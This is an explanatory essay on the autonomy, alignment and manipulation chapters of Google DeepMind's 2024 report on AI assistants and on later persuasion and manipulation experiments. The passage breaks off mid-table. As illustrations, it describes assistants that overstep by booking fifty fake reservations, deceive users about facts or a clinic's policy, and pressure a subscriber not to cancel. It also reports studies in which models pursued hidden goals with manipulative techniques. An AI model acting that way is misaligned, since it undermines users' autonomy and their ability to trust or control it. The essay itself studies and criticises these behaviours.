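# User autonomy, manipulation and persuasion in Google DeepMind's "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024)

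## The report, the values it proposes and how it was received

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), is a 274-page report on software that plans and acts for the people who use it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it on 19 April 2024. Its 20 chapters run from technical foundations through safety, manipulation, privacy and misinformation to economic and environmental effects. All but five of its 57 authors list a Google affiliation, including the three lead authors, Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling. One of the five is Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh. In their announcement, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) called the report the first systematic treatment of its subject and asked that people's relationships with assistants preserve the user's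 autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to govern their own life. That demand recurs in the report's chapters on alignment, influence and relationships.

### What counts as an assistant

The report defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or several domains, as the user expects. For example, if a user asks for a restaurant table, the assistant might ask about cuisine and time, check the calendar, search the web, offer some options and fill in the booking form.

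Acting as the user expects takes more than literal obedience. An assistant should avoid strategies the user would think improbable, and should check in before doing anything surprising. In a July 2024 interview with Hendrix (2024), *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, Vallor described an assistant that fails to do this. When a user asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary, it makes fifty fake reservations to fill the other tables, which keeps the restaurant quiet in a way no reasonable user would have expected.

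The definition describes what developers intend a system to do, so an assistant that malfunctions and sends the wrong email is still an assistant. The definition also includes no moral criteria. Gabriel and colleagues considered defining assistants as systems that promote autonomy or well-being but decided against it, because people reasonably disagree about what assistants ought to do. An assistant that manipulates its user therefore still meets the definition, and the report sets out its ethical standards elsewhere.

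### Foresight and its limits

Few such assistants existed in early 2024, so Gabriel and colleagues use a foresight method they call "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They start from the best available evidence about the technology and the people who use it, model how both might develop, and judge the possible outcomes in advance. They don't wait until the effects are certain because by then it will probably be too late to intervene. Groups of specialists wrote the chapters, and outside experts commented on them. In Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), Gabriel told the mathematician Hannah Fry that the work took almost two years and that he and his co-leads "pretty much asked everyone" to map their own expertise onto the topic.

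Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this method. Their list of risks is incomplete, and deployment will reveal others. Their team is made up mainly of subject-matter experts and has blind spots, which experiments and the participation of affected people could help to correct. They describe many of their own empirical statements as conjectures, and they warn in a footnote in Chapter 11 that their account of good relationships draws on Western philosophy and may carry a cultural bias. The report's statements about what an assistant "could" do to its user are therefore hypotheses supported by reasons, some of them good, but not by measurements.

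### Autonomy and consent

Two chapters define autonomy differently. Chapter 9, on influence, treats it as a kind of freedom, an inner state of "orderly self-directedness". Exercising it requires what the philosopher Gerald Dworkin called "procedural independence", which means that nothing is subverting the person's ability to reflect and decide rationally. Chapter 11, on relationships, starts from self-governance and describes an autonomous person as acting on their own motives rather than on motives that outside pressure has dictated or unduly shaped.

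The definitions overlap, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same case. A shopping assistant might spend a year encouraging a man's taste for expensive watches. He then compares models, reads the reviews, checks his budget and buys one. Nothing interferes with his reasoning while he chooses, so he seems to have procedural independence, unless that phrase covers the whole year. It is much less clear that the motive is his own. Assistants that people use daily have many opportunities for this kind of slow influence, and the wording in Chapter 11 is better suited to it.

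Chapter 11 also borrows a practical test from medical ethics, where respect for autonomy came to require consent. Following the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, Gabriel and colleagues hold that consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to consent, decides voluntarily (without control by others), and knows enough about what they are agreeing to.

Assistants make each of these conditions for consent harder to meet. Children, and adults with certain impairments, may lack the capacity for some decisions. Emotional dependence on an assistant can make consent less voluntary. New users of a general-purpose system cannot foresee most of what they will use it for, and many people never read the terms of service. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that accepting terms at first use is not enough. They suggest that assistants might borrow from shared decision-making in medicine,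 where doctor and patient each contribute what they know. They leave the protocol to further research, including how often an assistant can ask for consent before people tire of answering.

Neither definition uses the phrase "epistemic autonomy", the part of autonomy that concerns forming one's beliefs by one's own judgement. The nearest term is "cognitive autonomy", which Chapter 9 lists among the things that manipulation tends to degrade. Both definitions still imply the idea, since people cannot decide rationally on the basis of beliefs that someone else has manipulated, and the information condition on consent depends on this. But in both, beliefs matter mainly because decisions rest on them. Someone who takes every opinion on foreign policy from an assistant and never acts on any of them has given up some epistemic autonomy, and definitions built on motives and choices do not cover that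 loss well.

### Alignment among four parties

Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right ends, has a technical part and a normative part. Chapter 5, by Gabriel and Keeling, addresses the normative part, which is deciding what those ends should be and whose they should be. It is not enough for an assistant to follow its user's clicks and choices, because preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances, and because other people's interests also count. Gabriel and Keeling therefore treat alignment as a relation among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense in any of six ways, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

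| Failure | Example in the report | Does the example involve manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the assistant over the user | Manipulation of the user serves the assistant's goals | Yes |
| Favours the assistant over society | Manipulation of the user has a social cost, such as misinformation | Yes |
| Favours the user over society | The user dominates other people or passes costs on to them | No |
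| Favours the developer over the user | Manipulation of the user serves the developer's goals | Yes |
| Favours the developer over society | The developer gains while creating undue risk or undermining valuable institutions | No |
| Favours society over the user | A collective goal such as national security unduly limits the user's freedom | No |
| Harms the user, with no beneficiary | The technology breaks in a way that harms the user | No |
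| Harms society, with no beneficiary | The technology is unfair or socially destructive | No |

Manipulation appears in three of the eight examples of misalignment in Chapter 5's table, and in each of them someone or something other than the user benefits. But an assistant might manipulate a user into walking every day, which improves the user's health without benefiting the developer or anyone else. This counts as misalignment only if the loss of autonomy is itself a harm to the user, or a wrong that the table ought to include. Chapter 9 treats manipulation as a wrong because it fails to give a person's autonomy due respect, whether or not it does further harm. The table covers manipulation for the user's own good only if that premise is added.

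Much also depends on the word "disproportionately", for which Gabriel and Keeling offer no formula. They would decide what is proportionate using principles reached through a fair process of public deliberation, though they think intuition is enough in many ordinary cases. They also address a case that the table leaves out, in which an assistant might favour its user over its developer, for instance through privacy protections so strong that the product loses money. Such an assistant could be aligned with the right values and still fail commercially, which they do not consider a moral failure.

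Chapter 5 proposes a rule, which Gabriel and Keeling call tentative, for the relationship between user and assistant considered alone. An assistant is aligned with a user if it benefits them when they ask and in the way they expect. The conditions about asking and expecting are meant to protect autonomy. An assistant that worked out what was good for people and simply did it might improve their lives while leaving them "out of the loop". The rule also has limits, since an assistant should not be so loyal to its user that it harms everyone else.

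### Why "helpful, honest and harmless" falls short

A better-known standard was already in use, proposed in 2021 by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival AI company. It held that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling grant that this has worked well for chatbots, but they doubt it will be enough for systems that act in the world and become part of people's lives.

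They object that the illustrations of harm that came with the standard leave out effects that build up over long use, and effects on people who have no assistant. They also object that the standard would have an assistant balance one person's benefit against another's harm, even though rights may settle some conflicts without any weighing, for example where privacy is at stake. A further question is who gave a developer the authority to choose the standard.

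Two objections bear more directly on autonomy. Askell and colleagues value honesty because it makes an assistant more helpful and prevents harm. If those were the only reasons for honesty, a falsehood that benefited the user would be unobjectionable, and the assistant could manage the user's beliefs for the user's own good. Gabriel and Keeling cautiously suggest that a fuller account may need to value truth for its own sake. They also object that the standard leaves "interests" undefined and assumes that an assistant can always act on the overall balance of a person's interests. When someone wants something that is bad for their health, an assistant has to choose which of their interests to serve, and the standard gives no guidance on how to choose.

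### A request against the user's own interests

The rule in Chapter 5 faces the same difficulty. In Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* (2024), Gabriel pointed out that an assistant could give people advice they like instead of good advice, and that this raises a deeper question: "How do you know what is good for a person?"

A woman recovering from knee surgery might tell her assistant to cancel her remaining physiotherapy because the sessions take up her evenings. She has asked for this and expects the assistant to do it. But on any ordinary view of her long-term health, cancelling does not benefit her, so doing as she asks would satisfy only some parts of the rule.

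If the assistant cancels without comment, it follows her present preference but ignores the benefit. If it quietly leaves the bookings in place, or lies by telling her that the clinic does not allow cancellations, it may help her knee, but in a way she neither requested nor expects. Checking in with her fits the rule best. The assistant can remind her why the surgeon ordered the sessions, offer morning slots, and ask what she wants to do.

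If she answers that she understands and still wants to cancel, the rule, read strictly, supports no action, because cancelling brings no benefit and she has not asked for anything else. Gabriel and Keeling leave such conflicts to guidance from users and to principles that society chooses for the setting. The consent conditions in Chapter 11 give a more definite answer, although the report does not connect them to the rule in this way. If she has the capacity to decide, knows the risk and is not controlled by anyone, respecting her autonomy means cancelling.

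The case would be harder if she had told the assistant in January to hold her to the full course however much she complained. The rule would then permit some pushing back, because she asked for it and expects it. But she would have made two conflicting requests, and the rule does not rank them.

The rule also has a deeper weakness that better drafting would not fix, because an assistant can influence what its user asks for and comes to expect. Chapter 5 notes that powerful AI systems may have an incentive to shape people's goals to make them easier to fulfil. Both of the conditions meant to protect users could be met even when an assistant has taught its user to expect little, or to ask for whatever keeps them engaged. The rule therefore works only alongside an account of which kinds of influence are acceptable.

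### Reception

Axios, which had the report before publication, emphasized its four-way account of alignment. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind researchers call for limits on AI that mimics humans* focused more on human-like design and the loss of autonomy it might cause. In *Are we ready to navigate the complex ethics of advanced AI assistants?*, Maynard called the report one of the most comprehensive and thoughtful papers on responsible AI development he had read in a while. In February 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) featured it as the twenty-fourth framework in a catalogue of AI risks. The entry's risks include assistants manipulating users for the benefit of developers or third parties.

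An obvious objection to the report is that a company has written the ethics of a product it means to sell. Perrigo came close to raising it in *Iason Gabriel*, a profile for TIME. He praised the work, then recalled that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against consumers' needs. Google now makes most of its money from advertising. This history is a reason to doubt that a company will act on its own written warnings, but it does not refute anything in the report, which names the developer's gain at the user's expense as a form of misalignment.

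Vallor, one of the five authors from outside Google, was blunter, telling Hendrix that commercial incentives in AI are misaligned with the outcomes people want from it. According to the report's executive summary, the future depends largely on "the choices we make now". Vallor objected that "there is no we" in that sense, because particular governments, institutions and multinational corporations hold a disproportionate share of the power to decide. She wanted the public to share that power, and thought a wider conversation would not be enough. She thought such imbalances could be changed, and pointed to a long history of successful resistance to them.

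In the same interview, Gabriel was more hopeful about the market. He thought no effort focused on a sycophantic assistant, one that tells users what they want to hear, could be viable in the long term. He and Keeling give grounds for doubt in their chapter, where they warn that existing economic incentives could well produce assistants that users like but that fall far short of serving their well-being.

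Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject in a *Nature* article, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*. They kept respect for autonomy among their requirements for relationships with AI agents, alongside benefit, care and flourishing, but gave it a more practical and rather narrower meaning. Users should keep meaningful control over how deep and intense the interaction becomes, and agents should avoid behaviour that fosters excessive dependence. They dropped the 2024 report's language about acting on one's own motives. They also called for long-running studies, including randomised trials, of how extended use affects people, which would test some of the 2024 report's conjectures.

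### Developers' own rules

AI companies now publish rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI says a core reason for having it is the belief that more people should be able to use, understand and help shape AI.

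Chapter 5 offers a way to test rules of this kind. Gabriel and Keeling warned developers against relying only on responsiveness to intentions, and made benefit to the user a separate condition. In the physiotherapy case, a model that only had to follow instructions would cancel, and a model that only had to protect the user's health would refuse. Neither rule meets both of Chapter 5's conditions. Where a developer's rules share the report's values, that is weak evidence that the report influenced them, because respect for autonomy was common in medical ethics decades before any of these documents, and companies that sell similar products face similar problems.

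Publishing the rules addresses one complaint in the 2024 report, that developers often train models on principles outsiders cannot see. It does less to address the complaint about authority. Gabriel and Keeling had asked for principles that people with different viewpoints reach through a fair public process. The byline of the Anthropic constitution lists Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues and external reviewers, but a company that consults reviewers it has chosen still decides on the principles itself.

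## Rational persuasion, manipulation and other forms of influence

Chapter 5's rule depends on an account of acceptable influence, which Chapter 9 provides. That chapter, *Influence* (El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes five ways an assistant might change what its user believes or does. Suppose the user is an office worker who rarely leaves his desk, and the assistant is trying to get him to exercise more.

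Rational persuasion appeals to a user's capacity to reason, for example by giving him reasons. The assistant explains what exercise does for the heart, and he weighs that against his free evenings. Manipulation, in typical cases, bypasses that capacity by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts. The chapter's example is a pop-up that plays on the user's worries about his body by telling him to keep working out so that he is "date ready". Deception aims to give him a false belief, as when the assistant tells him his pulse is among the worst for men his age, although it has no such figures. Coercion leaves him no acceptable alternative, as when the assistant threatens to send his medical records to his employer unless he goes to the gym.

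Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. If an assistant learns that a user has just had a frightening diagnosis and triples the price of a training plan that evening, it exploits the user even if the plan does them good. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a traveller in the desert who charges someone dying of thirst a high price for water, which is exploitation even though both gain from the sale.

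The modes can overlap. The lie about his pulse is deception, and if it works by frightening him it is probably manipulation too. Some philosophers treat deception as a special case of manipulation and others do the reverse; the chapter does not take a side. It also defines all five modes without assuming that they are always wrong, so calling an act manipulative does not settle whether it is permissible. The chapter argues separately against manipulation on grounds of autonomy.

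Eight of the chapter's ten authors also worked on a companion paper with a simpler scheme, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024). It divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and counts deception as a kind of manipulation. It leaves out exploitation and physical coercion, which it treats as largely hypothetical for AI. It also acknowledges that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a human fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client's body in the same session.

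### Hard cases at the boundaries

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should have a child. She cannot know what parenthood is like until she is a parent, and by then it will have changed what she cares about. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argued in 2023 that trying to persuade someone who faces a choice like this can wrong her, even if the arguments are good. It may infringe her "revelatory autonomy", her right to learn who she will become by making the choice herself. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that this might limit what advice an assistant gives, and affect how it presents the advice and whether the user must ask first.

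The last of these seems the most important. If she asks what childcare costs, or what the arguments are on each side, an answer still leaves the discovery to her. Akhlaghi's objection is stronger against an assistant that has access to her diary and argues for the same conclusion every week without being asked. If the objection ruled out all advice, it would also stop her from consulting her sister, which seems too strict.

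Language models also produce plausible falsehoods that nobody planned. An assistant might say that a gym opens at six when it opens at eight. Chapter 9 defines deception as a strategy aimed at producing a false belief, so this is a mistake rather than deception, and the chapter expresses doubt that assistants literally intend anything. The companion paper's definition of manipulation does not mention intent. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change the user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the user's autonomy or the quality or integrity of their decisions. This definition covers a system that misleads people without anyone meaning it to and, read literally, even the mistake about the gym's opening time.

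The chapter also considers a speaker who says "Let's go to the beach, the weather is nice" when the weather is bad. The listener reasons from something that only looks like a reason. El-Sayed and colleagues doubt that this is rational persuasion, which matters for the experiments described below.

Many accounts hold that manipulation must be hidden. Michael Klenk, a philosopher who co-wrote the chapter, argued in 2022 that it can be open. For example, an assistant might tell its user that it is about to make him feel guilty for skipping a run, and then do it so well that he goes, even though he knows what it is doing. The chapter therefore treats covertness as common in manipulation, but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If that is right, telling users that an assistant is trying to influence them will not always protect them.

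Suppose instead that the user asked for the guilt because he knows that gentle reminders don't work on him. According to the chapter, it is plausible that assistants may use some kinds of pre-commitment and strategic prompting to help people reach their own long-term goals. Defining manipulation without condemning it is useful here, because the message may bypass his reasoning when he reads it and may still be permissible, since he thought about it beforehand and chose it.

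### Judging a single act of influence

Chapter 9 offers six considerations for deciding whether an act of influence is acceptable. Suppose a woman who pays monthly for an AI running coach mentions that she might cancel. The coach, which the company has trained to retain subscribers, replies that most people who stop lose their fitness within months, and that it would be sad to see her throw away a year of work.

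1. **Intent.** The company wants her fee and is at best indifferent to whether she needs a coach. This counts against the message, whatever one thinks about the intentions of software.
2. **Success.** She stays, though perhaps she would have stayed anyway. The chapter accepts that nobody may be able to tell, and says that a likelihood of success can be enough for concern.
3. **Opacity.** She knows that she is talking to a product. She does not know that the company trained it to give replies that reduce cancellations.
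4. **Threats and power.** There is no threat. If cancelling also deleted her training history, the company would have some hold over her.
5. **Benefits and harms.** The company gains a month's fee. She may gain fitness, but she loses money and some control over the decision.
6. **Relationship and expectations.** People expect a sales pitch from a shop, but she has come to treat this assistant as a coach.

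Most of this counts against the message. If she had earlier asked to be talked out of quitting, the intent, the opacity and the expectations would all change. The chapter does not weight the six considerations, so it cannot settle a case in which they conflict strongly, but it does show a developer which facts to find out.

### Mechanisms, remedies and their costs

The chapter then asks how an assistant could come to have this kind of influence, and proposes remedies for each mechanism.

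| Mechanism | Proposed remedies | Cost or limit the authors admit |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness and familiarity, including through personalisation | Less first-person language, a non-human voice, limits on memory and personalisation, reminders that the assistant is not a person | Less memory can make the assistant less useful, and human-like features can benefit users |
| Perceived knowledge and authority | Labels on search results, easy checking of sources, less authoritative wording | None stated |
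| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | Age limits with identity checks, a default "safe mode", monitoring for signs of crisis, reminders to take a break | None stated |
| False information | Retrieval and citation of sources, watermarks, advice to check facts | None stated |
| Lack of transparency | Telling users when and how the assistant is trying to influence them, giving a rationale, pointing to documentation | None stated |
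| Emotional pressure | Restrictions on flattery, bullying and gaslighting | Research with users must first establish what feels like pressure |

The chapter doesn't mention that identity checks and monitoring for signs of crisis both require a company to collect sensitive information about the people it means to protect. It also suggests technical work, such as analysing a system's incentives or looking inside a model for the parts responsible for deception, but acknowledges that the latter is ambitious and at an early stage.

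El-Sayed and colleagues warn that transparency, one of the remedies in the table, can itself be manipulative when it is selective. Their example is a fitness assistant that says it optimises for the user's health. The claim is true, but the assistant also optimises for how much time the user spends with it, or pursues the user's health only as a means to that. The user wrongly concludes that its advice to log in twice a day is meant to help his heart. The chapter concludes that transparency supports rational persuasion only when it is "full and non-selective".

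That standard is very demanding, since no adviser discloses everything. A more workable version would require disclosure of any goal that would change how the user takes the advice. One of the chapter's own remedies, having the assistant give "a plausible rationale" for its recommendations, could fail even this version, because a plausible rationale can leave out the reason that mattered.

### Five kinds of harm

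El-Sayed and colleagues group the possible harms under five headings. Physical and psychological harms include worsened distress and encouragement to self-harm. Privacy harms arise when an assistant gets people to disclose too much about themselves or others. Economic harms include income people lose when an assistant built for engagement takes up their working hours. Sociocultural and political harms range from broken friendships to manipulated voters.

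The fifth heading, "self-actualisation" harms, covers whatever hinders a person from pursuing a fulfilling life, and is the closest to the report's concern with autonomy. These harms include gradually losing control over the direction of one's life. A student might ask an assistant every term which courses to take, then which internships, then which city to live in. Each suggestion is sensible, and each moves her slightly towards options the system predicts she will accept. According to the chapter, when a system optimises continuously, it becomes hard to tell whether it is learning her preferences or steering her. She may not be able to tell either, because the preferences she would judge by have themselves changed.

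Another self-actualisation harm is loss of skill. If an assistant answers every question and completes every task, people have less need to think critically or learn to do things themselves, and may come to trust their own judgement less. The chapter also raises this concern about communities, which could lose some of their ability to make decisions together if assistants shape public debate.

People can lose skills without being manipulated. An honest assistant that drafts all of someone's letters for ten years could still leave him a worse writer. Most of the remedies in the table target misleading or pressuring behaviour, so they would not address this. Reminders to take a break come closest, but they seem weak against a habit that saves the user an hour a day.

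The companion paper by El-Sayed and colleagues also divides harms into outcome harms and process harms, a distinction that later research took up. Outcome harms result from what people end up believing or doing, while process harms come from the manipulation itself, which damages autonomy even if things turn out well. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, good arguments might persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows the child is allergic to it. El-Sayed and colleagues wanted developers to pay more attention to process, partly because they predicted that manipulative processes are likely to lead to harmful outcomes by leaving people less able to choose well.

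### Experiments on persuasion by argument

Chapter 9, published in 2024, cites a few studies in which language models changed people's views on policy about as well as human persuaders did. Much larger experiments followed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to persuade participants of a set position using one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

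Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion, reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", were less effective than that simple instruction. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one of the models remained.

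Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, which is some evidence, though not strong, against one of the chapter's mechanisms. The models in the experiment had only a participant's stated views and, in some versions, a few demographic facts, while the chapter's concern is an assistant that has months of history with a user who has come to trust it.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them what looked like reasons, but many of those reasons were false. Across all the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and the share tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

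The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims did predict success. The same version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation under the information strategy, too many for anyone to check in nine minutes. Some participants may have weighed the arguments, and others may have taken a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case, which is the kind of mental shortcut that manipulation exploits. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two, but it suggests that the chapter's doubt about the beach example applies on a large scale, to people who reason in good faith from things that only look like reasons.

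### Experiments on manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

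The researchers also measured behaviour. In the policy studies, for example, they asked participants to sign a petition and to donate part of a bonus of about three dollars or pounds to a campaign group. Participants learned afterwards that the group was fictitious.

In the policy conversations, another language model searched the replies for eight manipulative cues taken from the companion paper, including appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model being tested was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. Both were more effective than the cards at changing beliefs and collecting signatures, but neither significantly raised donations.

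In other cases, instructions to manipulate strengthened more beliefs about investments and reversed more preferences between supplements. Results also varied by country, with India differing from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Manipulative cues that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while those that maligned outsiders or sowed doubt about the participant's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations are exploratory, but Akbulut and colleagues found no clear relation between how often the model used manipulative cues and how much people changed. This weakens the companion paper's prediction that stopping manipulative processes will also prevent many bad outcomes, but not the argument that manipulation wrongs people whether or not it works.

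The study does not compare manipulation with purely rational persuasion. The model concealed its goal in both conditions, which makes both suspect by Chapter 9's standard of full transparency. Together with the political experiments, though, the results suggest that a well-informed, one-sided argument currently influences people about as much as appeals to guilt and fear do, and sometimes more. This complicates the chapter's view that rational persuasion is generally unproblematic. An assistant could avoid every manipulative cue on the list and still shift many opinions towards whatever its developer preferred.

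Models have also become more persuasive since the chapter rated them roughly equal to people. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which models out-persuaded political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar result.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. A representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company was tracking the capability with new evaluations that included human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) later presented the Gemini experiments alongside the threshold.

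The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably result in additional harm at a severe scale. Google calls this threshold exploratory. For models that reach it, Google recommends only moderately strict security against theft, arguing that the harm would develop slowly and that society has other defences.

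This is a much narrower concern than Chapter 9's. The framework classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that someone uses the model to cause harm on a large scale. The running coach that talks its subscriber out of cancelling would fall far below the threshold, even if it had a million subscribers and each lost a little money and a little control. Google says that other practices cover other risks, so the gap does not prove that it neglects them. But staying below the threshold does not show that a model respects autonomy, because the threshold does not measure that.

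### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Chapter 9 quotes a 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act. In the final text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones.

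Article 5(1)(b), a companion ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, changed more between the draft and the final text. The draft's list of vulnerabilities included "known or predicted personality traits", but the final list has only age, disability and a specific social or economic situation. An assistant that detects a user's anxious temperament and exploits it to sell them something therefore falls outside this ban. It might still fall under Article 5(1)(a), since the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give as an example messages that exploit a person's individual vulnerabilities to the point of significant harm.

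The guidelines also take a position on two of the philosophical disputes. They say that the ban can apply when people know that a system is trying to influence them but cannot resist, which is consistent with Klenk's view that manipulation need not be hidden. They also extend the ban to systems that learned to manipulate or deceive without any human intending it, although incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

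Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and that the guidelines are not binding. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to Article 5 in July 2026 and left both manipulation clauses unchanged.

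Because the law requires significant harm, it permits much that would be wrong by Chapter 9's standards. An assistant that manipulates someone into a daily walk does not violate Article 5. The student whose courses, internships and city all came from an assistant's suggestions would also struggle to make a case. She would need to identify a manipulative technique, a decision she would not otherwise have made, and a significant harm that followed from it. Harm could be hard to show, since she may be content with where she lives.

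## Human-likeness, trust and over-reliance

An assistant could come to steer a person's life, as in the student's case, without using any technique a court would call manipulative. According to chapters 10 to 12 of the 2024 report, this could happen because people tend to treat human-like things as human, and then to trust them and grow attached to them.

### From human-like cues to influence

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to non-human things. In Chapter 10, Gabriel and colleagues describe it as largely involuntary. People know more about other people than about anything else, so they draw on that knowledge when a machine talks to them, even if it resembles a person only slightly. Loneliness seems to make people more likely to anthropomorphize.

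Developers add some human-like cues on purpose, such as a name, a voice or a typing icon. Others come from training on text that people wrote. The chapter cites an estimate that a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training data contain statements that would seem human-like coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film. It lists cues such as a personal history ("I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger"), bodily needs ("I haven't eaten or slept since yesterday"), a relationship with the user ("You're my best friend") and a memory of which band the user likes. Gabriel and colleagues do not regard every cue as harmful.

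"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" argues that the impression that an assistant is human-like produces trust and emotional attachment. People tell more to an assistant that feels like a friend, and may defer to it. This gives the assistant and the company that built it considerable influence over what those people believe and do. According to the paper, this undermines users' autonomy even if nobody intended to manipulate them.

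That last claim is plausible for trust that depends on cues such as a warm voice, but too strong if it covers everyone who takes an assistant's advice. People defer to doctors and sisters without losing their autonomy. But suppose a widower has talked to the same warm-voiced assistant every evening for a year. He asks whether to sell his house, the assistant gives an honest and fairly sensible answer, and he sells because he feels that it knows him. His sister has earned his trust over decades and will have to face him if her advice turns out badly, whereas his trust in the assistant rests partly on a voice that would sound just as warm if the advice were poor.

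Gabriel and colleagues separate harms they consider observed or likely in the near term from more speculative ones. The near-term harms are loss of privacy, manipulation or coercion, over-reliance, shock when a trusted companion produces nonsense, and guilt about neglecting an assistant's supposed needs. The speculative harms would arise if human-like assistants became pervasive. People might prefer assistants to one another, become isolated as each hears only agreeable opinions, or end up unfulfilled because a machine cannot return their affection. Gabriel and colleagues accept that these hypothetical risks cannot guide development on their own.

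Later work supports the first step of the argument, that human-like cues shape users' impressions of an assistant. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured 14 human-like behaviours in four assistants released in 2024. A language model played the user in 960 conversations with each assistant. First-person pronouns and validation of the user each appeared in more than half of the messages from all four assistants. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the assistant's opening reply, so a single-question test would miss many of them.

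The researchers then asked 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many or few of these behaviours. People rated the human-likeness of the version showing many at 4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the other version. The experiment did not test whether seeing the model as more human-like leads to trust or attachment. *All Too Human?*, a follow-up to Chapter 10 by Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, accepts that the effects of human-like AI are often benign but repeats the warning about emotional connection and over-reliance.

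### Four values for relationships

Chapter 11 is about when a relationship between a user and an assistant is appropriate. It defines "appropriate" minimally, as "not inappropriate", so that people can decide for themselves what kind of relationship they want, if any. Gabriel and colleagues take four values from human relationships and link each to a risk.

| Value | What it requires | Risk | Example |
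|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The burdens do not consistently outweigh the benefits | Direct emotional or physical harm | A supermarket's AI meal planner suggests a drink that would produce chlorine gas |
| Flourishing | People can develop into who they want to be | Fewer opportunities for personal growth | A companion always agrees with its user |
| Autonomy | People act on motives of their own | Exploitation of emotional dependence | A persona designed for engagement leads users to share more private data |
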